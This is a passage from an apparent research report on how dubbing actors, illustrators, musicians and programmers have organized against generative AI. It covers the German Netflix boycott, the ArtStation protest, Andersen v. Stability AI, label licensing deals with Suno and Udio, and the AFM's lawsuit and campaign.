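Dubbing actors replace the dialogue of foreign films and series with a performance in the local language. AI threatens them in two ways. A company can clone the dubbing actor's voice, or it can clone the original star's voice and have the clone speak German or Spanish. The American contract's new rule on dubbing lets the star refuse. If the star agrees, the German actor who would have had the job has no say.

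The sharpest dispute so far has been in Germany. Netflix added a clause to its dubbing contracts that lets it train AI on the recordings, and in early January 2026 German actors began refusing to work for it. Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026) described this as a grassroots boycott. The actors' association VDS, which has about 600 members, supported it. The boycott counts as mobilization because the actors refused together and in public.

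German voice actors challenged Netflix even though it had been more open about AI than its competitors. Slator's *German Voice Actors Challenge Netflix Over AI Dubbing* quotes the VDS as saying that Netflix was the first streaming service to mention AI in its contracts. The clause gave actors a date, a text and an opponent to organize around, much as an expiring contract had done for the screenwriters. A company that trained AI on old recordings without mentioning it would probably have met less resistance.

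The boycott had visible effects. Magdalena Montasser, the German voice of Jenna Ortega in *Wednesday*, withdrew and explained why on TikTok, and some productions paused, according to the retailer Galaxus's magazine. But Netflix could also replace actors, as in the animated series *Stranger Things: Tales from '85*, where Peter Flechtner no longer voices Hopper, a character he had dubbed before. heise online's *Dispute over AI clause* also points out that the boycott affected only productions whose dubbing Netflix arranges itself, since films it buys often arrive with a German soundtrack.

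Netflix told the actors in a letter that they had misunderstood its plans, and invited the VDS to an informal discussion. According to the association's chairperson, Anna-Sophia Lumpe, Netflix also said in the letter that German audiences would get subtitles if the boycott continued. Lumpe could not tell The Independent exactly how many people were taking part, whereas a union that calls a strike knows which workers it has called out.

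The actors' side then split. The BFFS, a union of German actors, sharply criticized the VDS and warned that the boycott could have unforeseeable consequences, according to heise online's *Netflix Dubbing*. By early February, the boycott had led to an offer of talks and a threat, but no new clause.

Elsewhere, dubbing actors have mostly appealed to the public and to governments. French actors launched a petition in 2024 under the slogan *Touche pas ma VF*, roughly "hands off my French version." In Japan, 26 well-known voice actors began a video campaign that October against the unauthorized use of their voices. Mexican actors rallied in Mexico City in July 2025 after the national electoral institute published a video with a clone of the late actor José Lavat's voice. These campaigns can change a law or embarrass a company into withdrawing a clone, but they do not produce a contract that an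 actor can enforce.

Italy is an exception among these countries because its unions negotiate a national agreement for dubbing. Italian dubbing workers struck in early 2023, partly over pay and hours, which had gone many years without a new agreement. The agreement signed that December included protections against AI. Britain's actors also have a union, Equity, whose members voted overwhelmingly in December 2025 to refuse digital scanning, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026). The ballot was indicative, so it tested members' willingness to act but did not authorize action.

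### The same threat with and without a contract

American game performers and German dubbing actors do similar work and face much the same threat from voice cloning, but they are organized differently. Comparing them therefore helps isolate the effect of organization on mobilization.

The German actors had no union contract, yet they gave up work from a major client, some of them under their own names. This rules out the explanation that only workers with a union contract mobilize, at least in this occupation. The evidence fits a weaker explanation much better, that unions determine the form of protest. In the United States and Italy, where unions could bargain, actors struck and won contract terms. Where unions could not bargain, actors petitioned, campaigned or turned down jobs individually.

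Organization also seems to have affected how long actors could hold out. Both groups faced replacement by other actors. SAG-AFTRA signed agreements covering more than 160 games and told members which games were safe to work on, so strikers had other ways to earn money. German actors who refused to work for Netflix had to find other work on their own, while those who signed with Netflix would benefit equally from anything the boycott won. The German actors acted despite this free-rider problem, perhaps because the group is small and its best-known voices are hard to replace without audiences noticing.

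Several differences complicate the comparison. The Germans faced one company, which could fall back on subtitles, while the Americans faced ten that needed new performances for games already in production. The Americans also had recent experience, since this was their second video game strike in a decade. The two groups' demands also differed somewhat. The Germans wanted to stop a company from training AI on their recordings. On that issue, the much stronger American union has so far obtained only notice and a meeting from the film studios.

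## Illustrators: protest, lawsuits and refusal without a union

Illustrators began protesting against generative AI in December 2022, almost five months before the screenwriters walked out, and their first large protest targeted a website. Image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which make pictures from written descriptions, had spread quickly that year. Illustrators sell to publishers, game studios, advertisers and private customers, often one job at a time, so they would have no counterpart to the AMPTP to bargain with even if American law let freelancers bargain collectively.

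### The ArtStation protest

ArtStation hosts the portfolios of professional artists, many of whom work in games and film. Epic Games bought it in 2021, according to Creative Bloq's *ArtStation is finally taking action against AI art*. Art directors use the site to find people to hire, according to a lead artist on the game *SMITE* quoted in 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images*. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, recalls running an art feature at the games site Kotaku for over a decade, in which 90 to 95 percent of the portfolio links went to ArtStation. Leaving the site would have made artists harder to hire, so they had a good reason to stay and complain.

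In late 2022, AI-generated pictures began to crowd human work off ArtStation's front page. People were also adding "trending on Artstation" to their image-generator prompts, which steered the output toward the look of the site's most popular work, according to The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* (2022). Artists could therefore see two grievances on the same site, that the generators had learned from their pictures and that the output now competed with them for attention.

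The protest took off on December 13. GamesRadar+'s *ArtStation protests intensify after Epic says it won't ban AI images* credits much of it to the illustrator Nicholas Kole and the costume designer Imogen Chayes. For the first few days most users posted the same "no AI" image, by Alexander Nanitchkov, until copies filled the front page, as Kotaku Australia reported. Later they posted their own, more elaborate pieces. The Decoder put the number of participants in the hundreds, and 80 Level's *ArtStation Responds to the "No to AI-Generated Images" Protest* put it in the thousands. Both numbers are small compared with the site's millions of users, but the tactic did not need many people. Uploading a picture was free and took minutes, and each copy visibly added to the effect, so the free-rider problem was much weaker than it would be in a strike.

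ArtStation refused to ban AI images, writing that it did not want to become a "gatekeeper," according to Kotaku Australia. When its moderators removed protest images, users posted more, some with the words "Round Two, You're Not Listening," according to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*. By December 16 the site had added a "NoAI" tag, which inserts a line of code in a project's page that marks the work as off limits to AI systems. ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) announced that new terms of service also prohibited companies from training image generators on tagged work.

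ArtStation's artists had to turn on the tag themselves. Many wanted it on by default, as posts collected in PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) show. DeviantArt, another art website, had made opting out the default a month earlier (*UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets*, DeviantArt, 2022), so ArtStation could have done the same. PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art* reported that some users deleted their accounts. On December 23, Carter's *ArtStation is hiding anti-AI artwork images on its platform* (2022) reported that the company had confirmed it was hiding protest posts that it thought broke its terms of service.

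The default changed almost four years later, after Epic sold ArtStation in August 2026 to KitBash, which sells 3D models to artists and studios. In September KitBash turned the tag on for all new and existing work and began blocking known AI crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, according to 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*. KitBash gave the community's complaints as its reason, so the protesters deserve some of the credit. But the protest had not persuaded Epic to change the default, and anyone could have copied the untagged work for years before KitBash did. Plunkett summarizes artists' reactions as somewhere between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late."

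The site still permits AI images. One artist asked on X why it would not simply ban them, and Creative Bloq noted that the company replied without answering the question.

### Three artists go to court

In January 2023, a month after the ArtStation protest, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, along with Midjourney and DeviantArt, which had its own image generator. Their complaint alleged that the companies had trained models on billions of images taken from the internet without permission, according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*. *Andersen* was the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. If a judge certifies the class, a case brought by a few artists can benefit thousands, which suits an occupation without a union.

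In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the artists' claims, including those over the right of publicity (control over commercial use of one's name and likeness), as Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023) explains. He let them amend the complaint, and they added a fourth defendant, Runway.

On August 12, 2024, Orrick allowed the main copyright claims to proceed to discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. According to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, he found two theories plausible. One is that the model is itself an infringing copy because it contains the artists' works in a transformed form. The other is that distributing the model amounts to distributing the works. He added that both theories depend on whether the systems contain the works in some form, a question he would consider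 again at summary judgment, when a judge can decide a case without a trial.

That condition is central to the case. A trained image generator consists of numbers, not image files. If the artists can show that the numbers preserve their drawings well enough to count as copies, they have a strong claim. If the numbers capture only general patterns in how pictures look, both theories fail, and the artists would have to rely on the copying done during training.

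When Orrick made that ruling, the trial was due to start on September 8, 2026, but it did not, and there is now no trial date. In February 2026 he moved the summary judgment hearing from November 2026 to February 2027, a delay the artists had requested, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit* (2026). In September he moved it again at their request, over Stability AI's opposition. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) puts the hearing on September 29, 2027, along with arguments on whether to certify the class. He wrote that he did not expect to grant any more delays. The copyright claims survive against all four companies, and Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law.

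The artists have therefore won the right to collect evidence, but they have not won a ruling that anyone broke the law. In a separate case, a federal judge in California dismissed a 3D artist's proposed class action against Meta but allowed the artist to refile, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

### Leaving for Cara, and leaving Etsy

Some artists tried to protect their work with Glaze, which alters images to keep AI models from learning to mimic the artist's style, or Nightshade, which alters images to corrupt models trained on them.

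In 2024, other artists, angry at the AI policies of Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, signed up for Cara, a newer portfolio site. Plunkett reported that it grew from 100,000 users to 700,000 in five days. This is the largest number of people in any of the illustrators' protests, but it's also the easiest to overrate, because artists could join Cara without closing their Instagram accounts, and those with clients on Instagram had good reason to keep both.

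Sellers on Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, closed their shops in November 2026 over new terms that would let Etsy and its partners use sellers' content to develop and train AI from December 16. The illustrator Aaron Millard was among those who objected (The Straits Times, *Many Etsy sellers close up shop over site's new AI policy*, 2026). For animators who sell prints and stickers between jobs, closing a shop meant losing that year's holiday sales and years of customer reviews (Lang, *Artists Leave Etsy In Droves Over New AI Training Terms*, 2026). Etsy's sellers work in many trades, so illustrators made up only part of this protest.

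Sellers had already granted Etsy a permanent, royalty-free license to their content, including the right to let other companies use it. Okeke (2026), in *What Etsy sellers must know about new AI training rules*, compared the old and new terms and found that this license had not changed. The new terms added a clause that explicitly mentioned AI, which gave people something definite to oppose, as Netflix's dubbing contracts did in Germany.

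Etsy rewrote the terms on November 23, within days of the first reports. It promised not to train AI designed to replace sellers' creativity or to make "copycat versions" of their products. The concession was narrower than some headlines suggested, including *Etsy says it will not use sellers' content to train AI* (Moon, 2026). *Etsy Revises AI Training Terms Following Seller Backlash* (Morton, 2026) points out that Etsy kept its broad permission to train and that sellers in the United States still cannot opt out. *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that some longtime sellers are not coming back for the holidays.

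### What 378 artists reported

The survey by Jiang and colleagues is the fullest account of how visual artists are responding to generative AI at work. They recruited 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026 and checked that those from online communities were artists, for example by asking for a portfolio. The sample includes graphic designers, animators and tattoo artists as well as illustrators. Three quarters made their living mainly from art.

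Nearly all respondents (99 percent) disliked generative AI, and 92 percent disliked it strongly. Although 85 percent never used it in their work, 45 percent came across AI-generated images in their practice every day, and only 6 percent never did.

| Question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Believe they compete with generative AI | 80% |
| Report reduced income | 54% |
| Report fewer opportunities to earn income | 90% |
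| Report less job security or a less stable clientele | 75% |
| Report disruption to their employment or business | 61% |
| Work in an industry with organized labor | 38% |
| Belong to a labor organization | 12% |

Far more artists saw their opportunities shrinking than had lost income, and 43 percent were neutral on income. Many were therefore reacting partly to what they expected, as screenwriters did in 2023, though a Society of Authors survey in Britain also found illustrators reporting lost income. Although 137 people worked in an industry with a labor organization, only 43 belonged to one, so roughly seven in ten had not joined.

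Some artists feared that cheap, poor-quality AI work would push out good work. One illustrator and designer had tried the tools for still images and short animations and got nothing usable. A comic artist complained that AI images "look like crap" and that part of the public did not seem to care.

Jiang and colleagues warn that their survey may have attracted the angriest artists. Most respondents also lived in the United States, Canada or Europe. Recruitment could have added to the bias, since the first author, a professional illustrator, asked artists in his or her own social network to pass the survey on. Respondents who had just shown a portfolio to a fellow illustrator may have hesitated to admit to using AI.

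A broader survey found milder opinions. In *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024) surveyed 459 people between March and September 2023, drawing about half of their initial respondents from a commercial survey panel. Anyone who identified as an artist or worked in an arts-related field could take part, whether or not they made a living from art. Some 62 percent agreed that AI models threatened art workers, 45 percent agreed that the models were a positive development in art, and 22 percent agreed with both statements.

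The two surveys are more than two years apart and asked different people different questions, so they cannot show that artists' opinions have hardened. They do suggest that the 99 percent figure better describes a committed and well-connected part of the profession than everyone who makes art. Those artists are also the most likely to organize, so the survey behind that figure is more useful for explaining the protests than for measuring opinion.

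### How a norm works without a contract

Screenwriters can take a studio to arbitration if it breaks their contract's rules on AI. Illustrators have no such contract, but many face consequences for using AI. A scientific illustrator and concept artist told Jiang and colleagues that getting caught with AI art was a "death sentence" in any serious field because art directors would blacklist the offender immediately.

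Other enforcers control places where artists sell or show their work. One respondent said that most conventions ban AI from their artist alleys, where artists sell directly to fans. Comic-Con's art show used to accept AI images as long as they were not for sale. Its organizer told one critic that artists' loud complaints had pushed the office into a complete ban, according to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*. Dragon Con's organizers called the police to escort out a vendor who was selling AI art. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* notes that moderators of art forums on Reddit have increasingly restricted AI images. The online marketplace Cubebrush announced a ban in 2025, but users can still upload AI-generated items, which the site will make "essentially invisible," according to CG Channel's *Cubebrush bans AI content from its online marketplace*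 (2025).

Some clients also forbid illustrators to use AI because of concerns about copyright, quality or their reputation, and some buyers seek out human work. One illustrator and printmaker told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of AI art had brought in more customers.

This system partly solves Olson's free-rider problem. Illustrators who fear a blacklist or want to attract clients who prefer human work have a private reason to refuse AI, whatever they think of the cause. Some of the 85 percent who never use AI may be protecting their reputations, so refusal is not a pure measure of conviction.

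Enforcement also harms artists who do not use AI, because nobody can reliably tell a human picture from a generated one by looking, and people make accusations on suspicion. One respondent had seen artists who did not use AI wrongly accuse others of using it, and now records the making of most pieces as proof. Another described viewers who look at art less to enjoy it than to work out whether a machine made it. A union contract would normally give an accused worker a formal way to respond, but an illustrator can only offer the recording and try to persuade strangers to watch it.

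The larger weakness is that these penalties affect artists who use AI but not companies that stop hiring artists. A blacklist can keep a rival artist from selling generated book covers as hand-drawn, but it cannot stop a publisher from generating its own covers.

### Freelancers can refuse, and staff often cannot

Jiang and colleagues found that clients or bosses encouraged AI use for about a third of respondents, discouraged it for another third and did neither for the rest. Most of the respondents discouraged from using AI were freelancers or dealt directly with clients, while those encouraged to use it tended to have formal jobs.

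Freelancers can choose their clients, and some picked those who opposed AI. One illustrator found that publishers strictly prohibited it, while advertisers were less strict. But some clients send AI-generated pictures and ask the artist to work from them, and refusing to use AI doesn't keep a client from leaving. One graphic designer was surviving on a single contract so specialized that it was hard to replace, and attributed this to luck.

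For staff artists, refusing can mean defying a manager. One respondent's former boss had said that employees needed to embrace AI if they wanted a future at the company, although every department that tried it reported that it did some things much worse. An animator said AI use was encouraged so strongly that it felt mandatory. Another artist avoided the subject with managers to keep the peace. Staff artists without a union lack the kind of contract clause that stops studios from requiring screenwriters to write with AI, even though American employees, unlike freelancers, generally have the legal right to unionize.

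Illustrators' public protests are therefore a poor guide to conditions inside companies. The artists with the most freedom to refuse AI tools also have their own portfolios, shops and followers, so the public sees their objections but not the employees who quietly use the tools under orders.

### Rules without payment

Illustrators, like the German dubbing actors, show that an occupation can mobilize without a union contract. For four years they have protested, sued, changed websites and policed one another with little help from organized labor. They have won default protection against AI training on ArtStation and DeviantArt, a limited promise from Etsy, bans at conventions and a court order that lets their copyright claims proceed. Identifying with their craft may help explain why they kept going.

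Illustrators have no pay terms comparable to the fee game performers receive for every 300 generated lines. One reason is that they have mostly directed their demands at websites, and a website that does not sell art for training has no training income to share. ArtStation's policy is not to license members' work to AI companies. The NoAI tag likewise lets artists refuse AI training but does not set a price for it.

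In the survey by Lovato and colleagues, about half of the artists said they did not need compensation and cared instead about who profited from their work. The most common answer was that the artist did not need to profit but did not want for-profit companies to profit either. The professionals Kyi and colleagues interviewed all wanted payment. The difference probably arose because many artists in the larger survey sample did not make a living from their art. Artists who want their work left out of training and artists who want a fee can join the same protest, but they would have trouble agreeing on what to ask for in a negotiation.

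Lawsuits are the most likely way for illustrators to get money. Book authors who accused Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, of pirating their work for training reached a $1.5 billion settlement, which a federal judge has approved, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. Like illustrators, they had no union contract with the company they sued. But that settlement was over pirated books, while the legal theories Orrick allowed to proceed in *Andersen* depend on what an image model contains. If he declines to certify the class after the hearing in September 2027, a victory would bring money only to the artists named in the suit.

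## Musicians: campaigns for consent and payment

In the 1940s the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) forced record companies to pay for the work that live bands were losing to records. The union now wants a share of the money that generative AI brings in. Its main opponents are again the record companies, which have begun licensing their recordings to AI developers.

### The recording ban of 1942–44

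By the early 1940s, radio stations and venues with jukeboxes were playing records where they might once have hired a band. The musicians on those records had usually received a single session fee. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), ordered members to stop recording from August 1, 1942. The union had organized nearly all of the country's professional instrumentalists, so record companies had few others to hire. Most singers weren't members, and some recorded with a choir instead of an orchestra.

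Decca settled in September 1943, but the two largest companies, RCA Victor and Columbia, held out until November 1944. They relied partly on old recordings. When the film *Casablanca* made "As Time Goes By" popular during the ban, Victor couldn't record a new version, so it reissued Rudy Vallée's 1931 recording, which became a hit.

Under the settlements, the companies paid the union a royalty on each record sold, starting at a quarter of a cent on the cheapest. That was less than 1 percent of the price of a 35-cent record, and a million sales raised $2,500. The union spent the money hiring its members to play free public concerts, so the fund helped musicians who had lost work to records, whether or not they had ever made one. In 1947 Congress barred employers from paying into funds that a union ran alone. After a second recording ban in 1948, the companies agreed to finance a new fund under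 an independent trustee.

Singers, who bargain with the major labels through SAG-AFTRA, now have a similar arrangement for AI. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025), a label that makes a track with a purely synthetic voice must pay streaming royalties into a fund as though a person had sung it. This resembles the "Tilly Tax" on synthetic actors that film studios would not consider. The requirement probably costs the labels little, because it doesn't apply to the many synthetic songs that other people upload. SAG-AFTRA reports that members ratified the contract with 97.69 percent in favor and that it runs until December 31, 2026.

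### Who acts for musicians

When a singer records somebody else's song with a hired guitarist, the record label usually owns the recording, while a publisher controls the song on the writer's behalf. A collecting society, such as PRS for Music in Britain or GEMA in Germany, licenses the song for public performance and broadcast. The singer earns royalties under an individual contract. The guitarist receives a session fee and usually owns no part of the recording or the song.

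All of these people lose if AI developers train on music without paying, but once a developer pays, they compete for the money. The label may be able to license the recording without asking the guitarist, and perhaps without asking the singer. A famous singer can negotiate over licensing, and associations of artists and managers lobby on behalf of singers and bands. The guitarist depends largely on the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which represents about 70,000 musicians in the United States and Canada.

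### The silent album

On February 25, 2025, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, Annie Lennox and Damon Albarn, released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. Its 12 track titles form a sentence telling the British government not to legalize "music theft" for the benefit of AI companies. The composer Ed Newton-Rex, who had resigned from Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, organized the project.

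The government had proposed letting developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, and its public consultation on the plan closed on the day of the release. ArtStation's users had objected to the same kind of default. Opting out is even harder for musicians, because copies of their recordings sit on countless websites they don't control.

Joining the album required almost nothing of a musician, so the album largely avoided the free-rider problem. Ministers later stopped describing the opt-out as their preferred option, but record labels, authors and newspapers had also campaigned against it, so the album was only part of the reason. Everyone in music could support the demand that developers ask permission, because the campaign did not have to settle who would give permission or who would be paid.

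### Lawsuits that became licenses

In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, whose services generate complete songs from a written description. Musicians now want a share of the licensing money that these suits led to. Some musicians have also sued, including the country singer Tony Justice, who filed proposed class actions against both services in June 2025 on behalf of independent artists.

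The labels' first case against Suno concerns 560 recordings. In September 2026 Universal and Sony filed a second over 60,202 more, as PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports. American law sets damages at up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant willfully infringes, so the theoretical maximum is $84 million in the first case and about $9 billion in the second. Suno argues that its training was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. It has asked the court to pause the second case until the court rules on fair use in the first. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), motions that could decide the first case are not due until June 22, 2027.

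Universal and Warner had meanwhile started making deals. Universal settled with Udio on October 29, 2025, and licensed recordings and songs for a new subscription service, according to Manatt's *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. Warner settled with Udio in mid-November and, days later, became the first major label to settle with Suno. On September 9, 2026, Suno released v6, a new family of models, with Warner, BMG and Believe, which distributes independent artists' music. Suno also agreed to retire its older models, which *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a condition of the Warner settlement.

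Suno's chief executive said that its v6 model contained no data from Universal or Sony. The two labels allege that Suno found a roundabout way to train it on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

Little is public about what the deals give artists. According to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026), the partner labels receive part of Suno's revenue and decide how to distribute it. The companies have not disclosed the sums or which artists consented. Warner chose which recordings to supply, and individual artists can opt in to future products for payment, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Warner, BMG, and Believe Partnerships* (2026). Artists therefore seem to have a choice about future products that they may not have had about training.

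### "These rights are not yours to sell"

Thirty-one organizations of artists, songwriters and managers published an open letter to record companies and publishers on June 22, 2026. Their main complaint, according to Music Business Worldwide, was that major labels and publishers were writing to tell artists and songwriters that they would be opted in to AI uses by default. The organizations also said that new contracts included AI clauses as a standard condition of signing.

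The organizations asked for specific consent that an artist could refuse without penalty, and for a stated split of revenue among the creator, the label and the AI company. Game performers' 2025 contract already limits what a studio can ask a newly hired actor to approve. Recording artists have no union contract with such a rule on training, and a new band has little power to remove a clause that the label puts in every contract.

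Annabella Coldrick, head of Britain's Music Managers Forum, said that artists and managers had supported the labels on consent and now wanted the same from them. "These rights are not yours to sell," she said. The IFPI, the record labels' international trade body, replied that its members had sued infringers and developed licenses that returned revenue to artists. This may be true, but it does not answer the complaint, because a label can pay artists something while deciding the amount alone.

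In November 2026 the AI company Sonilo announced a license with Symphonic, a distributor of independent music, that promises to pay artists for training on their music. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) pointed out that questions remained about royalties, consent and creative control.

### The session players' lawsuit

In June 2026 the AFM sued Universal and two Warner labels in federal court in New York. The union says the labels licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without telling or paying the musicians who played on them. It has not sued Sony, which had no deal with Udio to dispute, according to Complete Music Update's *AFM insists 'new use' clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026).

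The case depends on a 1999 clause in the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, the contract between the AFM and the major labels. When a label uses a recording in a way the agreement does not cover, the clause requires it to pay the musicians as if it had brought them back to record for the new purpose, at the rate in whichever union agreement covers that kind of session. For example, if a label licensed an album track for a commercial, the rate would come from the union's agreement for commercials.

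No union agreement sets a rate for recording music to train AI. Warner therefore argues that the clause "has nothing to point to" and that it owes the musicians nothing. The union replies that the clause covers every new use, including those without a rate. It says the 1999 bargain let the companies reuse recordings for purposes nobody yet knew about, as long as they paid. As a fallback, the union argues that songs made with Udio may later be streamed or put in videos, and union agreements do set rates for those uses.

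Warner's reading fits the clause's method of calculating payment. But newer uses are less likely to have a rate, so a clause about new uses would, oddly, fail for the newest ones. The union's reading avoids this problem but gives the court no figure, so the two sides would presumably have to negotiate one.

In August the labels asked Judge Edgardo Ramos to dismiss the case, and the union filed its opposition in September, according to Houghton's *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (2026). If the case goes ahead, the union may gain access to the confidential licenses and learn which recordings the labels handed over. If Ramos dismisses it, the union can still bargain for payment. The labels will find it awkward to refuse to discuss AI pay in contract talks because they have argued that it belongs there.

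### "Human Made, Human Paid"

Those talks had begun in Los Angeles in January 2026, shortly before the recording agreement expired on January 31. A second round opened in New York on March 10. The next day the union rallied in Times Square and invited actors, screenwriters, stage and film crews and Teamsters to join (AFM, 2026). *Musicians Take On A.I* (Elsila, 2026) reports that the chant was "If A.I. learns, we should earn!"

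On October 20 the union launched a public campaign called "Human Made, Human Paid," with a petition and endorsements from musicians including the jazz bassist Ron Carter. Houghton (2026), in *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign*, sets out its three demands:

- consent, a right for musicians to approve or refuse the use of their performances to train AI or build clones;
- credit, when developers use recordings featuring union musicians as training data;
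- compensation, a direct share of revenue when labels license recordings to AI companies.

The third demand would be the easiest to put into practice. Elsila explains that a guitar riff becomes part of a model's learned patterns, and that the model's output may resemble the riff in style without copying it. Nobody could reliably measure how much one guitarist contributed to a generated song. But a label knows which recordings it licensed and how much it received, so a contract could divide that sum without tracing each musician's contribution to the output.

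Consent would be harder to arrange, because several musicians may have played on the same recording and one refusal could block its use. *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), published on the artists' rights blog The Trichordist, argues that musicians still have grounds to ask for it, because a label that owns the copyright in a recording does not automatically have the rights to a performer's voice or identity. This argument is stronger for a singer or a soloist with a recognizable sound than for a violinist in a section of twelve.

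The union's talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records were due to resume on November 3, nine months after the old agreement expired. AI is one of several issues. A member of the union's negotiating team told AFM Local 47's *SLRA Negotiations Report* that musicians also needed better payment records and usable healthcare contributions.

### Why the union hasn't repeated 1942

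Elsila argues that the union has leverage because developers need millions of recordings, but the labels own most of those recordings and can license them even during a strike. The old catalog helped the companies survive a strike in 1942. AI companies are licensing the old catalog itself, so a strike now would stop new sessions without interrupting the income that musicians want to share. This may explain why the union turned to the courts and the public. Striking actors had more leverage because game companies needed new performances to finish their games.

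The union also covers only part of the occupation. Ray's *We Need a Union*, a petition from the group Indie Musicians of America, asked the AFM to use the talks to win benefits for musicians on independent labels that the majors distribute. The petition also demanded that the majors not license recordings for AI training without the musicians' consent. According to Relix's *Independent Musicians Submit "We Need a Union" Petition*, the petitioners accused the union's recording negotiators of believing that AI did not affect them. The petitioners threatened to organize separately if the AFM didn't meet their demands.

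### Fear, use and income

The collecting societies have paid for much of the research on what musicians think. The largest early survey, with about 15,000 responses from members, was part of a 2024 study by the consultancy Goldmedia for GEMA and its French counterpart, SACEM. Some 35 percent of respondents had used AI in their music, and 71 percent feared that it could stop musicians from making a living. The consultants also forecast that 27 percent of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. The societies want to sell licenses to AI companies, so they have an interest in alarming figures.

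In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis found no broad fall in earnings when he compared artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, using American data up to 2024. Music directors and composers had an exposure score of about 0.70, the highest of the artistic occupations he lists, against 0.18 for actors. The scores measure what language models can do, so they may miss voice cloning, which actors fought. The data also end before most of the growth in generated music.

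Willingness to use AI varies within music as well. *Perceptions and integration of generative artificial intelligence in creative practices and industries* (Tsao, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 57 studies, lists classical music among the fields most resistant to AI.

The French streaming service Deezer publishes some of the clearest figures on competition from AI. *Skivbranschen tvingas närma sig AI-musik* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about half of all new uploads. Deezer said in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that these tracks drew only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If that rate still held, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up well under 1 percent of the service's streams.

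These figures may understate how large an audience AI music could attract. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so their share might be higher on a service that doesn't. New uploads of any kind also compete with decades of existing songs. Some AI acts do find listeners. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) describes The Velvet Sundown, a "band" that gained more than 850,000 monthly listeners on Spotify within weeks, before its self-described creator revealed that it was AI-generated. Still, the figures suggest that by late 2026 AI had taken little of musicians' streaming audience. The labels were already receiving licensing income, which gave musicians a more immediate reason to organize.

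### A share of the money

Some musicians want AI music kept out. The United Musicians and Allied Workers (UMAW) calls on streaming services to reject AI-generated tracks, and wants Congress to require the services to pay human recording artists directly. But the largest campaigns ask for control and payment. On its campaign page, *Human Made Human Paid*, the AFM says it is "not here to fight technology," and the composer Will Wells, who supports the campaign, told Houghton much the same. A right to refuse AI training could lead some musicians to withhold their work, but it would also help others negotiate a price.

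Session players complicate the explanation that people mobilize over AI when they own and license their work. They generally own no part of the recordings they play on, yet they have a lawsuit, a petition and a place at the bargaining table, while many independent musicians who own their recordings have only a petition. Under the session players' contract, a label that reuses a recording may owe them more money. Screenwriters also usually give up the copyright in their scripts, but they receive residuals. In both occupations, a long history of being paid again for old work seems to have mattered more than owning it.

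## Programmers: rapid adoption, then union drives in 2026

Most programmers write code that belongs to their employer, which owes them nothing more for reusing it. They have no equivalent of a screenwriter's residuals or a session player's new-use clause. Programmers nevertheless sued over generative AI before ChatGPT was released, and two months before the illustrators in *Andersen* did. At work, though, they adopted the tools quickly, and from 2022 through 2025 few of them organized to change how their employers used AI. That changed in the spring of 2026, when workers at several large employers started petitions and union drives within weeks of one another.

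### Four years of surveys

The longest record of programmers' views on AI comes from the annual survey run by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The survey has covered AI tools since 2023.

| Year | Use AI tools | Favorable view of AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% |
| 2026 | 80% use AI for at least an hour a day | 62% |

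Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) provides the rates of use up to 2025, and its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which drew 30,903 responses, provides the latest figures. In 2026, 22 percent of respondents had an unfavorable view of AI.

Approval fell while use grew, perhaps because the keenest programmers adopted AI first and reluctant ones followed, some because they were told to. Part of the 2025 drop may also be due to a change in who was asked, since the 2023 and 2024 surveys asked only people who used AI tools or planned to.

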